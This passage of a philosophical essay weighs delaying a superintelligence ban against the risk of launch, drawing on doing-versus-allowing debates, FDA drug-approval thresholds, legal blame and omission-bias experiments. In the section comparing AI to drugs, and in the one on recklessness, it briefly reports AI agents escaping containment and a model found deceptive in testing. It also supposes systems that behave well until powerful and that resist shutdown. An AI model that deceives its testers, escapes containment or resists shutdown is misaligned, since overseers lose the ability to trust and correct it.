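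Opponents of the death penalty often say that a state kills when it executes a murderer, but merely fails to prevent murders when it does not. Sunstein and Vermeule replied that a government always has some set of laws about murder, and that choosing laws without the death penalty is as much a decision as choosing laws with it. They imagine an absolute monarch who defines murder and sets its punishments. It would be ridiculous for her to say, when her subjects kill one another, that she is free like anyone else not to get involved, because her own laws affect how many of them die.

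Sunstein and Vermeule make the same point about civil law. A court that lets a factory pollute a neighbor's air gives the factory a right to pollute, so the court is not neutral. Similarly, a government with no law on superintelligence gives companies a right to build it. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a government cannot excuse a ban on superintelligence by saying that disease killed the patients, or excuse permitting it by saying that a company killed everyone else. In the earlier timing model, deaths from delay and deaths from superintelligence would then have the same weight, and the government should wait 8.3 years, as a consequentialist would, instead of 19.8.

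But individuals always face choices too. Someone who watches a swimmer drown has chosen to watch, and defenders of the doctrine still say that this person only allows the death. Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, accepts that governments cannot help acting. He objects that the doctrine separates doing harm from allowing it, rather than action from inaction, and that people can allow harm by acting. A state has chosen a policy both when it executes someone and when its laws fail to deter a murderer. But it starts the sequence of events that kills the person it executes, while the murderer starts the one that kills the victim.

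Lee also thinks the argument proves too much. In 1995 Congress repealed the federal speed limits, and a later study attributed 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal. If a government kills people whenever its policies lead to deaths, Congress killed those people, and it might even have a duty to impose an absurdly low speed limit. Sunstein and Vermeule could answer that rejecting the distinction is only the start of the analysis, since they accept that a highway may be worth building even though the project will predictably kill some workers. But that answer requires weighing deaths against benefits, as consequentialists do, and they had said that deontologists could accept their argument too.

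### The state as lifeguard

Even if a government can merely allow harm, the usual reasons for judging that less severely than doing harm may not apply to it. Sunstein and Vermeule list three reasons that might apply to individuals: people who injure others tend to have worse characters than people who fail to help, a general duty to help would restrict everyone's freedom, and a legal system would struggle to judge everything people failed to do. These reasons give officials little excuse for failing to prevent harm. Officials can hardly claim, for example, that citizens infringe their liberty by asking them to prevent workplace deaths.

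Levinson, in *Personal Morality and Political Justice*, compares the state to a lifeguard. If a swimmer drowns near a crowded beach, it would be unfair to blame everyone there, but the lifeguard had a special duty to attempt a rescue. A state has far more power to prevent harm than any individual, and people created it partly for that purpose. Individuals may also refuse to spend all their time helping strangers because they have families and plans, but a state has no life of its own and exists only to serve its people.

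American courts nonetheless treat the state much like a private person. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned a four-year-old boy whose father beat him, causing permanent brain damage. County social workers had left the boy with his father despite repeated reports of abuse. The Supreme Court held that they had not violated his constitutional rights. Sunstein and Vermeule explain such rulings mainly by the limits on what judges can enforce. Levinson thinks constitutional law borrowed its standards from rules for ordinary people, and that those standards fit states badly. On either view, someone with no legal claim against the government could still have a strong moral complaint.

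Levinson's account also makes it harder to measure how much worse off a ban makes anyone. In his example, a landowner says environmental rules have reduced the value of her beachfront property. The same rules may have stopped the beach from washing away, and the government may have built the road to her door. A patient who blames her illness on a superintelligence ban could be in a similar position if the government had paid for her treatment and funded the research that made the AI possible. She would still have a complaint about the ban, but nobody could calculate her loss by imagining her life without a government.

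These arguments mostly concern the freedom to refuse help. They don't address the reason Quinn and Woollard thought most important, a person's authority over their own body. Someone shelled by an army loses that authority as completely as someone shot by a neighbor, whether or not the army has a life of its own to lead. A state could therefore have no special permission to let people die and still be fully bound by the constraint against killing them.

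### Executions and regulations

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepted that governments have special moral duties. She did not dispute Sunstein and Vermeule's general view of government in civil regulation, but denied that it applied to criminal punishment. An execution is a purposeful killing, whereas a state that deters murderers too weakly is at most knowing or reckless about the deaths that follow. Punishments can also be unjust because they are disproportionate, unequal or degrading. Steiker warned that without such limits, a state might have to use crueler punishments than execution, or harm criminals' innocent relatives, if that would deter enough crime. *Killing in Good Conscience* likewise objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument would justify other injustices by the state.

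Steiker's argument gives little support to officials who ban superintelligence, because a ban is civil regulation. Her warning is a bigger problem for a government that wants to develop superintelligence quickly. If a state were justified in committing any injustice that prevented a greater number of deaths, it would be justified in testing dangerous systems on people who had refused to take part, to obtain cures sooner.

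Steiker describes a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend, who then murders the child. The mother cannot excuse herself by saying she did nothing, because she had a duty to act. But how guilty she is depends on what she knew and wanted, and she would be guilty of first-degree murder only if she had wanted the child to die. By the same reasoning, officials who delay superintelligence may fail in a duty to the sick, but Andreessen's word "murder" does not fit those who delay because they fear a catastrophe.

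Lee doubts that this settles when a state may kill to prevent other deaths. Suppose a friend has stolen 19 of your 20 Picassos and plans to take them sailing in a storm. He will return them if you destroy the one you still have. Deliberately destroying a painting may be worse than carelessly losing one, but you might still be right to destroy one to protect the other 19. To show that a state must not execute one person to prevent 18 murders, Steiker needs a rule against purposeful killing that applies even when killing would save more lives.

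Such a rule requires the state to have intentions, and a legislature's intention is hard to identify when its members voted for a law for different reasons. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2007 that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm is even more doubtful for states than for individuals. Citizens who depend on a government for protection have reason to care what its policies do to them, whatever its officials intended. A state could accept Enoch's argument about intention and still distinguish between doing and allowing harm, but it would have to defend that distinction separately. Levinson cites Enoch in arguing that both distinctions suit states badly.

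### Do special duties close the gap?

A parent who lets their own child starve does something appalling, and a state also has a duty to protect its people. Lee uses a series of cases to ask how much difference such duties make. In the first, a prison guard offers to free five children Sophie has never met if she shoots a prisoner named Bruno. If she refuses, Bruno will go free and the children will stay in a prison where they may well die. Perhaps she must not shoot. Lee finds it much less clear that Sophie would be right to refuse if the children were her own, and less clear still if Bruno had murdered her husband and escaped punishment.

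Lee concludes that the difference between doing and allowing harm matters most between strangers, and that a state and its citizens are not strangers. He admits that people may react differently to his cases. He also accepts that it is wrong for a father to kill a stranger to give the organs to his five dying children. Special duties can therefore make failing to protect people much more serious without removing the constraint against killing.

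In Lee's most difficult cases, Bruno is a murderer. The people a superintelligence might kill have done nothing wrong, so they are more like the stranger whose organs the father wants. Many of them would also be foreigners, since the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. The US government has a special duty to protect American patients, but it has the same duty as anyone else not to kill foreigners.

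A government's special duty to protect its citizens also applies whether it permits a launch or prevents one. The government fails in that duty if it lets a company launch a superintelligence that kills them, or if it needlessly delays a cure. The duty alone therefore cannot settle when to launch. It mainly means that the government cannot excuse either choice by saying it only allowed the harm.

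Lee thinks Sunstein and Vermeule noticed that governments are unusual moral agents but did not take the idea far enough. A state has enormous power to use force and forbids others to punish criminals themselves. In return, it must respect limits such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, even though some of the guilty people it acquits will go on to kill. A state could have similar obligations toward AI companies. It might have to produce evidence and follow a fair procedure before closing a laboratory, even if a faster decision would save more lives on average. It would also need legal authority to force a company to release a system, however many patients wanted it.

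### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

Drug regulators have long had the kind of power that Amodei wants officials to have over advanced AI. A company cannot normally sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. In countries that allowed it, thousands of women who took it during pregnancy had babies with missing or shortened limbs. Her caution prevented a disaster, but the same caution also delays drugs that turn out to work, and people die whom those drugs could have saved.

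Statisticians call the approval of an ineffective drug a Type I error and the rejection of an effective one a Type II error. A regulator could avoid every Type I error by rejecting all drugs, and every Type II error by approving them all. In an ordinary trial, researchers compare patients who receive the drug with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. They set a threshold for the difference between the groups, usually so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. They recruit enough patients to give a drug with a useful effect about an 80% chance of passing.

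These numbers do not depend on how deadly the disease is. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argue that they should. The paper estimates the harm from each kind of error, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes, and includes harm to people who receive ineffective treatment during the trial. It then finds the trial size and threshold that minimize the total expected harm. For someone with advanced pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug is much worse than taking an ineffective one with side effects, so the best threshold for such drugs is 27.9%, about 11 times the usual one.

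The table gives Montazerhodjat and Lo's thresholds for four diseases. The last column is only an illustration, because it assumes each trial is the size at which it would miss 20% of effective drugs at the usual threshold, whereas they would change the size too.

| Disease | Ineffective drugs that pass | Effective drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at the usual threshold | 2.5% | 20% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 29% |
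| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 3% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1% |

If companies tested 100 ineffective and 100 effective drugs for pancreatic cancer, a regulator using the usual threshold would approve two or three ineffective drugs and reject 20 effective ones. With the higher threshold, it would approve 28 ineffective drugs but reject only one effective drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, later put the best threshold at between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. A different model, described in UCLA Anderson Review, gives a recommended threshold of 6.3% for HIV drugs.

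By this standard the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. The calculation has limits, though. If more than a quarter of ineffective drugs could pass, companies would have a stronger incentive to test drugs they did not expect to work, and doctors would learn less from an approval.

The calculation also gives a death the same weight whether it results from approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one. It is unclear that a regulator does harm by approving a bad drug, so the doctrine of doing and allowing may not justify giving those deaths more weight. The company makes the drug, a doctor prescribes it and the patient swallows it, while the regulator only stops forbidding the sale. When the regulator rejects a good drug, it blocks a sale that both the company and the patient want, which on several accounts is worse than allowing harm. So the doctrine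 could favor approving drugs more readily.

A better defense of caution is that patients and doctors rely on a regulator's approval as a sign that someone has checked the evidence, so an agency that approves a bad drug has misled them as well as failing to protect them. The public would probably rely on a government license for a superintelligence in the same way, and a license granted after careless tests might be worse than no licensing system.

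### Victims nobody can name

Regulators may also be cautious because they get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something good. If an approved drug kills people, newspapers can name at least some of them and report that the FDA failed. Deaths caused by the late approval of a good drug are harder to see, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls them an "invisible graveyard". FEE is a free-market organization, and the article argues that the FDA is far too conservative.

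These victims are hard to identify even after the drug proves effective. A trial may show that a drug saves 10 of every 100 patients, but not which of the previous year's dead it would have saved. Their doctors will have recorded the disease as the cause of death. Sunstein and Vermeule think people neglect such "statistical lives" because of a cognitive flaw, and that whether a government can identify victims in advance doesn't matter morally. The public tends to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, which may add to the pressure on regulators.

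Campaigners sometimes estimate the deaths caused by a regulator's delay by multiplying the lives a drug saves each year by the length of the delay. Such totals are a poor guide to whether the regulator was too slow. They count only drugs that turned out to work and leave out the harm prevented when the same waiting period exposed bad ones. The calculation also usually depends on the assumption that doctors would have used a drug just as widely before trials had shown whom it helped. An estimate of the deaths from delaying superintelligence would be flawed in the same way if it counted only the cases in which the system proved safe.

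### Is banning a drug a way of killing?

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* that officials who ban a drug do more than let patients die, because they threaten to punish people who would sell it and so interfere with patients who are trying to save themselves. She thinks governments must respect an adult's choice to take a drug, just as doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment. She would let agencies test drugs and certify the ones that work, while leaving adults free to take the others.

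One objection is that a ban can kill only a patient whom the drug would have saved, and most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Officials who stop a patient from buying a useless drug do not shorten her life. Flanigan could reply that they still override her choice, and that some patients would have lived. But when nobody knows whether a drug works, describing the ban as killing is at least misleading, since the ban may be just as likely to protect the patient.

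Critics also worry that if patients could buy any experimental drug, fewer might join a trial in which they had an even chance of receiving a placebo, and companies would have less reason to pay for trials. Future patients would then have more drugs to choose from but less evidence about which ones worked. Flanigan's certification system would preserve some of companies' incentive to run trials, because they would want the agency's endorsement, but it is unclear whether that would be enough. Someone who thinks patients own their bodies will also ask why a dying person should have to go without a drug so that others can learn from the trial.

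### The Abigail Alliance

A group of patients tested a similar argument in court. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001. She had been unable to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help, because she did not qualify for the trials. The FDA approved one of the drugs, cetuximab, for head and neck cancer in 2006. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA in 2003. It argued that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed the first stage of safety testing. The Alliance asked the government only to stop preventing the sale of these drugs, not to provide them or pay for them.

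In 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Alliance by two votes to one. The full court reversed that decision in 2007 by eight votes to two, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The majority found no right to experimental drugs in the country's history and traditions. It also considered an old rule that makes people liable for intentionally stopping someone from giving another person necessary aid. The rule covers situations much like the philosophers' cases about blocking a rescue. The majority answered that nobody had shown that these drugs were necessary to save anyone, and that an untested drug could hasten a patient's death.

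The court ruled on what the US Constitution requires, not on whether the FDA had done harm. But the judges' point about evidence also applies to superintelligence, because a patient cannot show that officials blocked her rescue if nobody knows whether the AI would have saved her.

In 2018 Congress passed a law that lets some seriously ill patients try drugs that have completed the first stage of testing without the FDA's permission, but it does not require companies to supply them. The FDA was already granting nearly all the individual requests it received, so a patient's main obstacle was often the company. On most philosophical accounts, a company that refuses to supply its own drug merely allows the patient's death. So the patient may gain a stronger moral position against the government without getting any closer to treatment.

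### How superintelligence differs from a drug

A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, so Flanigan can base her argument on the right to take risks with one's own body. Antibiotics are an exception, because overusing them breeds resistant bacteria that can kill people who never took them. Many people who think adults should be free to take an experimental cancer drug would still let governments restrict antibiotics. The case for restricting a dangerous superintelligence is much stronger, because it could kill people in every country, including those who had asked their governments to ban it.

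Drug companies can also start with a few dozen volunteers and recruit thousands only if the early results are good. A company can test an AI system in a closed environment, but a deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, and in 2026 AI agents escaped from environments meant to contain them. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the size of a trial should depend on how many people its result will affect, so a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than one for 10,000. A superintelligence would affect more than eight billion people, and no trial on a small group could show how it would behave once it had the power to harm all of them.

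Finally, a company can withdraw a bad drug. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Some patients had already died, but the withdrawal protected everyone who would have started taking it later. Nobody could count on being able to withdraw a superintelligence that resisted being switched off.

The same method of weighing errors can lead to a much stricter rule for superintelligence than for pancreatic cancer. Suppose a finished system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If officials wrongly approve it, all 8.2 billion people die. If they wrongly reject it, they delay a safe system that would have prevented every death, and 62 million people die in each year of the delay. With a one-year delay, raising a dangerous system's chance of passing by one percentage point adds 8.2 million expected deaths, while raising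 a safe system's chance of failing by one point adds 558,000. Officials should therefore accept an increase of up to almost 15 points in the chance of rejecting a safe system to reduce the chance of approving a dangerous one by one point.

If every rejection lasted ten years, they should accept only about one and a half extra points. A regulator that can reconsider quickly therefore has reason to be much stricter about approval than one whose refusals last a decade.

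## Who is more to blame, and how do people assign blame?

If a regulator wrongly rejects a safe superintelligence, or a company launches a dangerous one, millions of people could die. The regulator and the company might still deserve different amounts of blame, because blame depends on what people knew and wanted as well as on what happened. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame someone more for a harmful act than for an equally harmful failure to act, whether or not the person deserves it.

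### Blame for unjustified decisions

Someone accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason to think the act was right, or at least permissible. An excuse is a reason to blame the person less even though the act was wrong, for example that someone had lied to them.

The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns whether a decision is justified, so it is less helpful once we know that the decision was not. As Quinn argued in reply to Rachels, blame then depends mainly on motive and expected harm. An unjustified delay could therefore be as blameworthy as an unjustified launch.

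The expected harm might be very different, though. Suppose a company launches a system with a 5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, an expected loss of 410 million lives. If a government held back a safe system that could prevent every death, the delay would have to last more than six and a half years to allow as many deaths, or 13 years if the system could prevent only half of all deaths. By Quinn's standard, an unjustified launch is therefore usually worse than a short unjustified delay, but only because it puts more lives at risk.

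### Comparing someone who waits with someone who launches

Foreseeing deaths is different from intending them. People who delay superintelligence know that others will keep dying of disease in the meantime, while people who launch it may honestly believe that a catastrophe is unlikely. According to *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, you do not intend a death if your action would still have succeeded had everyone survived. By that test, hardly anyone on either side intends the deaths. Jeremy Bentham used "intend" more broadly, so that people "obliquely" intend the consequences they expect. Even in that sense, people who delay would intend the deaths only if they were confident that the system would have prevented them.

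Motives are often mixed. A developer may want both to cure cancer and to get rich, and an official may want both to protect the public and to avoid a scandal. One way to judge them is to ask what they would do if the selfish reason disappeared. A developer who would lose interest in the cures if a competitor got the profits deserves less credit for good intentions. So does an official who would stop worrying about safety if nobody could trace a disaster to the ministry.

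Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault. A company that launched a system without testing it could not excuse itself by saying it had seen no sign of danger. Similarly, officials who never asked how many patients might die because of a delay could not defend themselves by saying nobody had told them.

A government that delays superintelligence also has a different kind of control from a company that launches it. The government can usually end the delay if it was a mistake, but it becomes more blameworthy if it keeps an unjustified ban in place after learning that the system is safe. The company may be unable to reverse a launch, which is a reason to expect more care beforehand.

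People usually blame someone less for a wrong choice if the right one would have required a large sacrifice. A company that waits may lose revenue and customers, while an official who approves a safe system risks only criticism if it fails. Neither has much of an excuse for choosing wrongly, since lost money and criticism are minor compared with millions of deaths. A junior engineer who helped with a launch to avoid losing a job and a visa would have a better excuse.

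### Recklessness, negligence and the duty to rescue

The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, distinguishes two kinds of carelessness. People are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They are negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. In both cases, their conduct must fall far below what we expect of a reasonable person.

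An executive who went ahead with a launch despite thinking it had a 10% chance of killing everyone would be knowingly taking a substantial risk. The launch would be reckless if the risk was also unjustifiable. The executive might cite Bostrom's calculations to justify the risk, and a critic might answer, as Häggström did, that nobody had asked the people at risk.

These definitions could give companies a reason not to look for danger. A company that tests a system and finds it deceptive, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, cannot deny that it knew of the risk, but a company that ran no tests could say that it was only negligent. Courts partly address this problem by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it.

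Officials who delay a safe system can also disregard a substantial risk of death. But criminal law rarely punishes people for failing to prevent harm unless they had a legal duty to act. The common law of England and most American states includes no general duty to rescue strangers, so a strong swimmer may legally watch a stranger drown. The law does impose a duty on parents, on people who created the danger, and on people who began a rescue and left the victim worse off. Under these rules, a company that shelved its own model would not have breached any duty to patients. But if it had launched a system that began attacking people, it would have a duty to try to stop the attack.

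Some places legally require people to help someone in grave danger. Vermont can fine those who fail to help up to $100, and France can imprison them for up to five years. But French law requires help only when it would not endanger the rescuer or anyone else, and launching a superintelligence would hardly meet that condition.

The law is also easier on companies that withhold products than on companies that sell them. Baron and Ritov noted in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994) that American law made drug companies liable for harm from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to make vaccines. In medicine, the US Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), ruling that a state may forbid doctors to help patients kill themselves while letting patients refuse life support.

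Some of the law's reasons for treating omissions leniently do not apply to superintelligence. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, point out that people often fail to help out of ignorance, while a harmful act usually takes more effort and so suggests stronger intent. A government that debates a ban for months before passing it is not ignorant or inattentive.

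### If the gamble succeeds

Suppose a company launches a superintelligence that has a 20% chance of killing many people, but it cures cancer instead. The executives would probably become heroes. If it had killed a million people, they might have gone to prison for the same decision, made for the same reasons.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this problem moral luck. It seems unfair to blame people for things they cannot control, yet we constantly do. In one of Nagel's examples, a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for the negligence. Nagel also thought that if the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and harsher rule, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring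 on their compatriots, even though the attempt was noble. He saw no easy way to reconcile this kind of blame with the sense that it is unfair.

Michael Zimmerman suggested that a careless driver who happens to kill someone is to blame for more things than an equally careless driver who doesn't, but is not more to blame. On this view, executives who gambled on launching a superintelligence and succeeded deserve as much blame for gambling as if the launch had killed a million people. Someone who thinks results matter could reply that the victims' families would have a complaint that nobody has when the launch succeeds.

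Another explanation is that a bad result is evidence that the gamble was more dangerous than it seemed. Suppose we think a launch was equally likely to carry a 1% or a 20% risk of disaster. A disaster raises the probability that the risk was 20% from 50% to about 95%, while a success lowers it only to about 45%. We therefore learn much more about the unlucky executives than about the lucky ones, whose success is only weak evidence that they were careful.

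The public would probably still favor the lucky executives. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that people decide whether an act was wrong mainly by considering what the person believed and wanted. When they assign blame or punishment, they also consider whether the person caused any harm. They might therefore agree that a launch was wrong however it turned out, yet demand severe punishment only if it went badly.

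Luck also affects how people judge those who delay, but its effect is harder to see. If a government holds back a system, the public may never learn whether it would have been safe. The government could look foolish if another country launched a similar system successfully, or wise if that launch ended in disaster, although neither result would change what its officials knew when they decided.

### Vaccines and salad dressing

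Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied it with a choice that partly resembles launching a superintelligence, because the same action could save or kill a person. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Most people would vaccinate only if the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov reported that reluctant participants would accept a risk of about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept none.

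On average, then, the reluctant participants treated a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu. Giving deaths from a launch the same double weight in the earlier timing model would extend the best wait from 8.3 to 11.8 years.

The reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told people that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. People might similarly be more willing to accept a risky launch if its victims would have died soon anyway, but a catastrophe would also kill many young and healthy people. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012), reluctance rose when some children belonged to a high-risk group that no available test could identify. The overall risk was the same, so the missing information apparently put participants off.

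Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), doubted that such studies show a general preference for inaction. Critics have argued that some parents refuse on principle to expose a child to any risk of death, and that asking people to name a maximum death rate is a confusing way to measure what they would choose. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994) provides some evidence from real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed surveys to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. The bias was more common among mothers who resisted the vaccine, though these readers may not have been typical parents.

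Spranca and colleagues used simpler stories. In one, a club tennis player named John is due to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. Before dinner the previous night, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and 68% of the students rated keeping quiet as less bad.

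John wants Lendl to get sick in every ending, but readers might suspect he wanted it less when he kept quiet. Spranca and colleagues therefore told 36 people that John was just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it himself. Of the 33 who agreed that John's intention was the same either way, only 10 thought recommending it was worse. Other changes to the questionnaire may explain some of the drop, but people seem to care much less about the difference between acts and omissions when they know the person would have acted if necessary.

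A third experiment was closer to a regulator's choice. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. Treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In half the cases, the experimenters swapped the two percentages. On a scale from −100 to 100, 48 participants rated treating an average of 16 points lower than doing nothing. The gap was 23 points when they imagined being a public health official and 11 when they imagined being a physician, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Most people still preferred the safer option. Participants favored the more dangerous one in 13% of comparisons when it meant doing nothing, and in 2% when it meant treating.

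### How large is the effect?

In Spranca's first experiment, each student saw all the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans who each read only one ending of each story. Those who read about a harmful act rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. A gap of this size means that about two-thirds of the people who read about the act would judge it more harshly than the average person judged the omission. People who read about the act also awarded the victim more compensation.

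The same experiment tested the effect of luck. In the witness story, people judged the witness 0.40 standard deviations more harshly if the police fined the innocent driver. In the tennis story, it made little difference whether John won the match. Outcomes may influence blame much more in some situations than in others.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average gap between acts and omissions was again 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or quite large. The gap was wider for judgments of morality and blame than for people's decisions. Some tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish positive results, but the gap remained after most corrections for this. A person's role also seemed to matter, which could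 be important for officials with a duty to protect the public, but there were too few studies to be sure.

### Does the public think blocking a rescue is doing harm?

Philosophers disagree about people who remove or block a protection against harm. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports three experiments on the public's views of such people. Each experiment had 240 American participants, who read one of eight short stories in which a runaway cart injures Tom. In half the stories, another man, John, knew Tom would get hurt and could easily have behaved differently, while in the other half he had no way of knowing.

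Participants in the first experiment had to call the case either doing or allowing harm, and those in the second could also choose "enabling harm". Those in the third rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the stories in which John knew and the second for those in which he didn't.

| What John does | "Doing", not "allowing" | "Enabling", if available | Should compensate (1–7) |
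|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped it | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| Puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Fails to put a rock in the cart's way | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

A government that blocks a lab is most like John in the case where he blocks Tom's escape. If the government knew the lab's system would save people, the public might hold it almost as responsible as someone who pushed the cart. If it could not have known, the public might treat it like someone who merely failed to help. But John had no good reason to put down the rock, whereas a government would usually say it was protecting people from the system.

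Barry and colleagues concluded that enabling is a separate category from doing and allowing. This is less convincing because more than half of the participants chose "enabling" even when John pushed the cart himself without knowing about Tom, which philosophers generally regard as a clear case of doing harm. Some may have wanted a milder word for what an innocent person did. The individual percentages are also imprecise, since only 30 people read each story.

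### Moral opinions affect what counts as doing

People are more likely to describe behavior as doing harm if they think it is morally bad. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found this in two experiments, reported in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*. In a later study, participants were three times as likely to say that John did harm by removing a rock when he knew about Tom, even though he removed the same rock either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar finding by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues about the end of life. People tend to say that a doctor who follows a patient's wishes allowed the patient to die, but that a doctor who ignores those wishes ended the patient's life.

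Judgments about causation also influence moral judgments. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge acts more harshly than omissions mainly because they see someone who acts as the cause of the harm. In the tennis experiment, 26 students thought John's silence was less bad and gave clear answers about causes. Of these, 22 said that he had played a smaller part in causing the harm.

These findings suggest that reasoning about blame can be circular. Someone who already thinks a ban on superintelligence is wrong is more likely to say that it kills patients, and may then blame the government more for that reason. Someone who thinks the ban is wise is more likely to say that disease killed them, so neither description is a neutral basis for assigning blame.

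In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that the order of an act's good and bad effects influenced whether participants called it killing, but the intention of the person acting influenced whether they thought it was wrong. Participants apparently did not decide that an act was wrong by first deciding that it was killing. A campaigner who persuaded the public that a ban "kills" might therefore change fewer minds about the ban than expected.

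### Is omission bias a mistake?

Spranca and colleagues called the pattern a bias because they assumed that acts and omissions with the same intentions and results are morally equal. Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing reject that assumption, so the experiments cannot refute them. The experiments also cannot prove the doctrine, because the two-thirds of students who showed the pattern could be wrong, and some gave poor reasons, such as that Lendl should have asked what was in the dressing.

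The vaccination study is better evidence of a mistake than the tennis story, because parents who want their child to survive but refuse the option that makes survival most likely are failing by their own standard. Someone who thinks it is worse to poison Lendl than to let him poison himself isn't undermining any goal of their own. A person who turned down the safer of two options for their own future would be more like those parents. It would be harder to accuse someone of bias for refusing to endanger other people without their consent.

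People may care less about doing and allowing when they compare options directly. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked people about policies of knowingly harming a resource to prevent greater harm. When they judged a policy on its own, their approval depended partly on how strongly they believed in moral rules. When they judged both options together, total harm influenced their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. These results may not show that people abandon the doctrine when they consider all the facts, because a resource has no rights over its own body, and Woollard's theory also permits destroying one rare tree to save several.

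Fiery Cushman told Brown University (2011) that the people who treated acts and omissions alike showed the most evidence of careful, deliberate thinking. He emphasized that his research did not show whose moral judgment was right. People can reason carefully from a false theory, and a quick reaction can be correct.

### The 600 lives

The most serious psychological challenge to the doctrine comes from a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise probably kill 600. One group read that the first plan would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first plan. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first plan, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds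 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first plan, although both groups had the same options.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to people minding a loss more than missing an equally large gain. The first group compared each plan with 600 deaths, so the survivors looked like a gain, while the second compared it with no deaths, so the dead looked like a loss. The philosophers Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have used such results to question whether we can trust our intuitions about killing. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because we see it as a loss and see a failure to rescue as a missed gain. If rewording can turn a loss into a missed gain, the difference between them may not matter morally.

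Both sides of the argument over superintelligence could exploit this. If a campaigner says that AI could save 62 million people a year, delay sounds like a missed gain. Andreessen instead compares the world with one in which the AI already exists, which makes delay sound like taking lives.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to measure how much such wording matters. In experiments where different people read different versions, wording changed moral judgments by about 0.50 standard deviations on average, but by only 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The effect is therefore real but probably modest, and unlike in the case of the 600 lives, it does not usually reverse what most people think.

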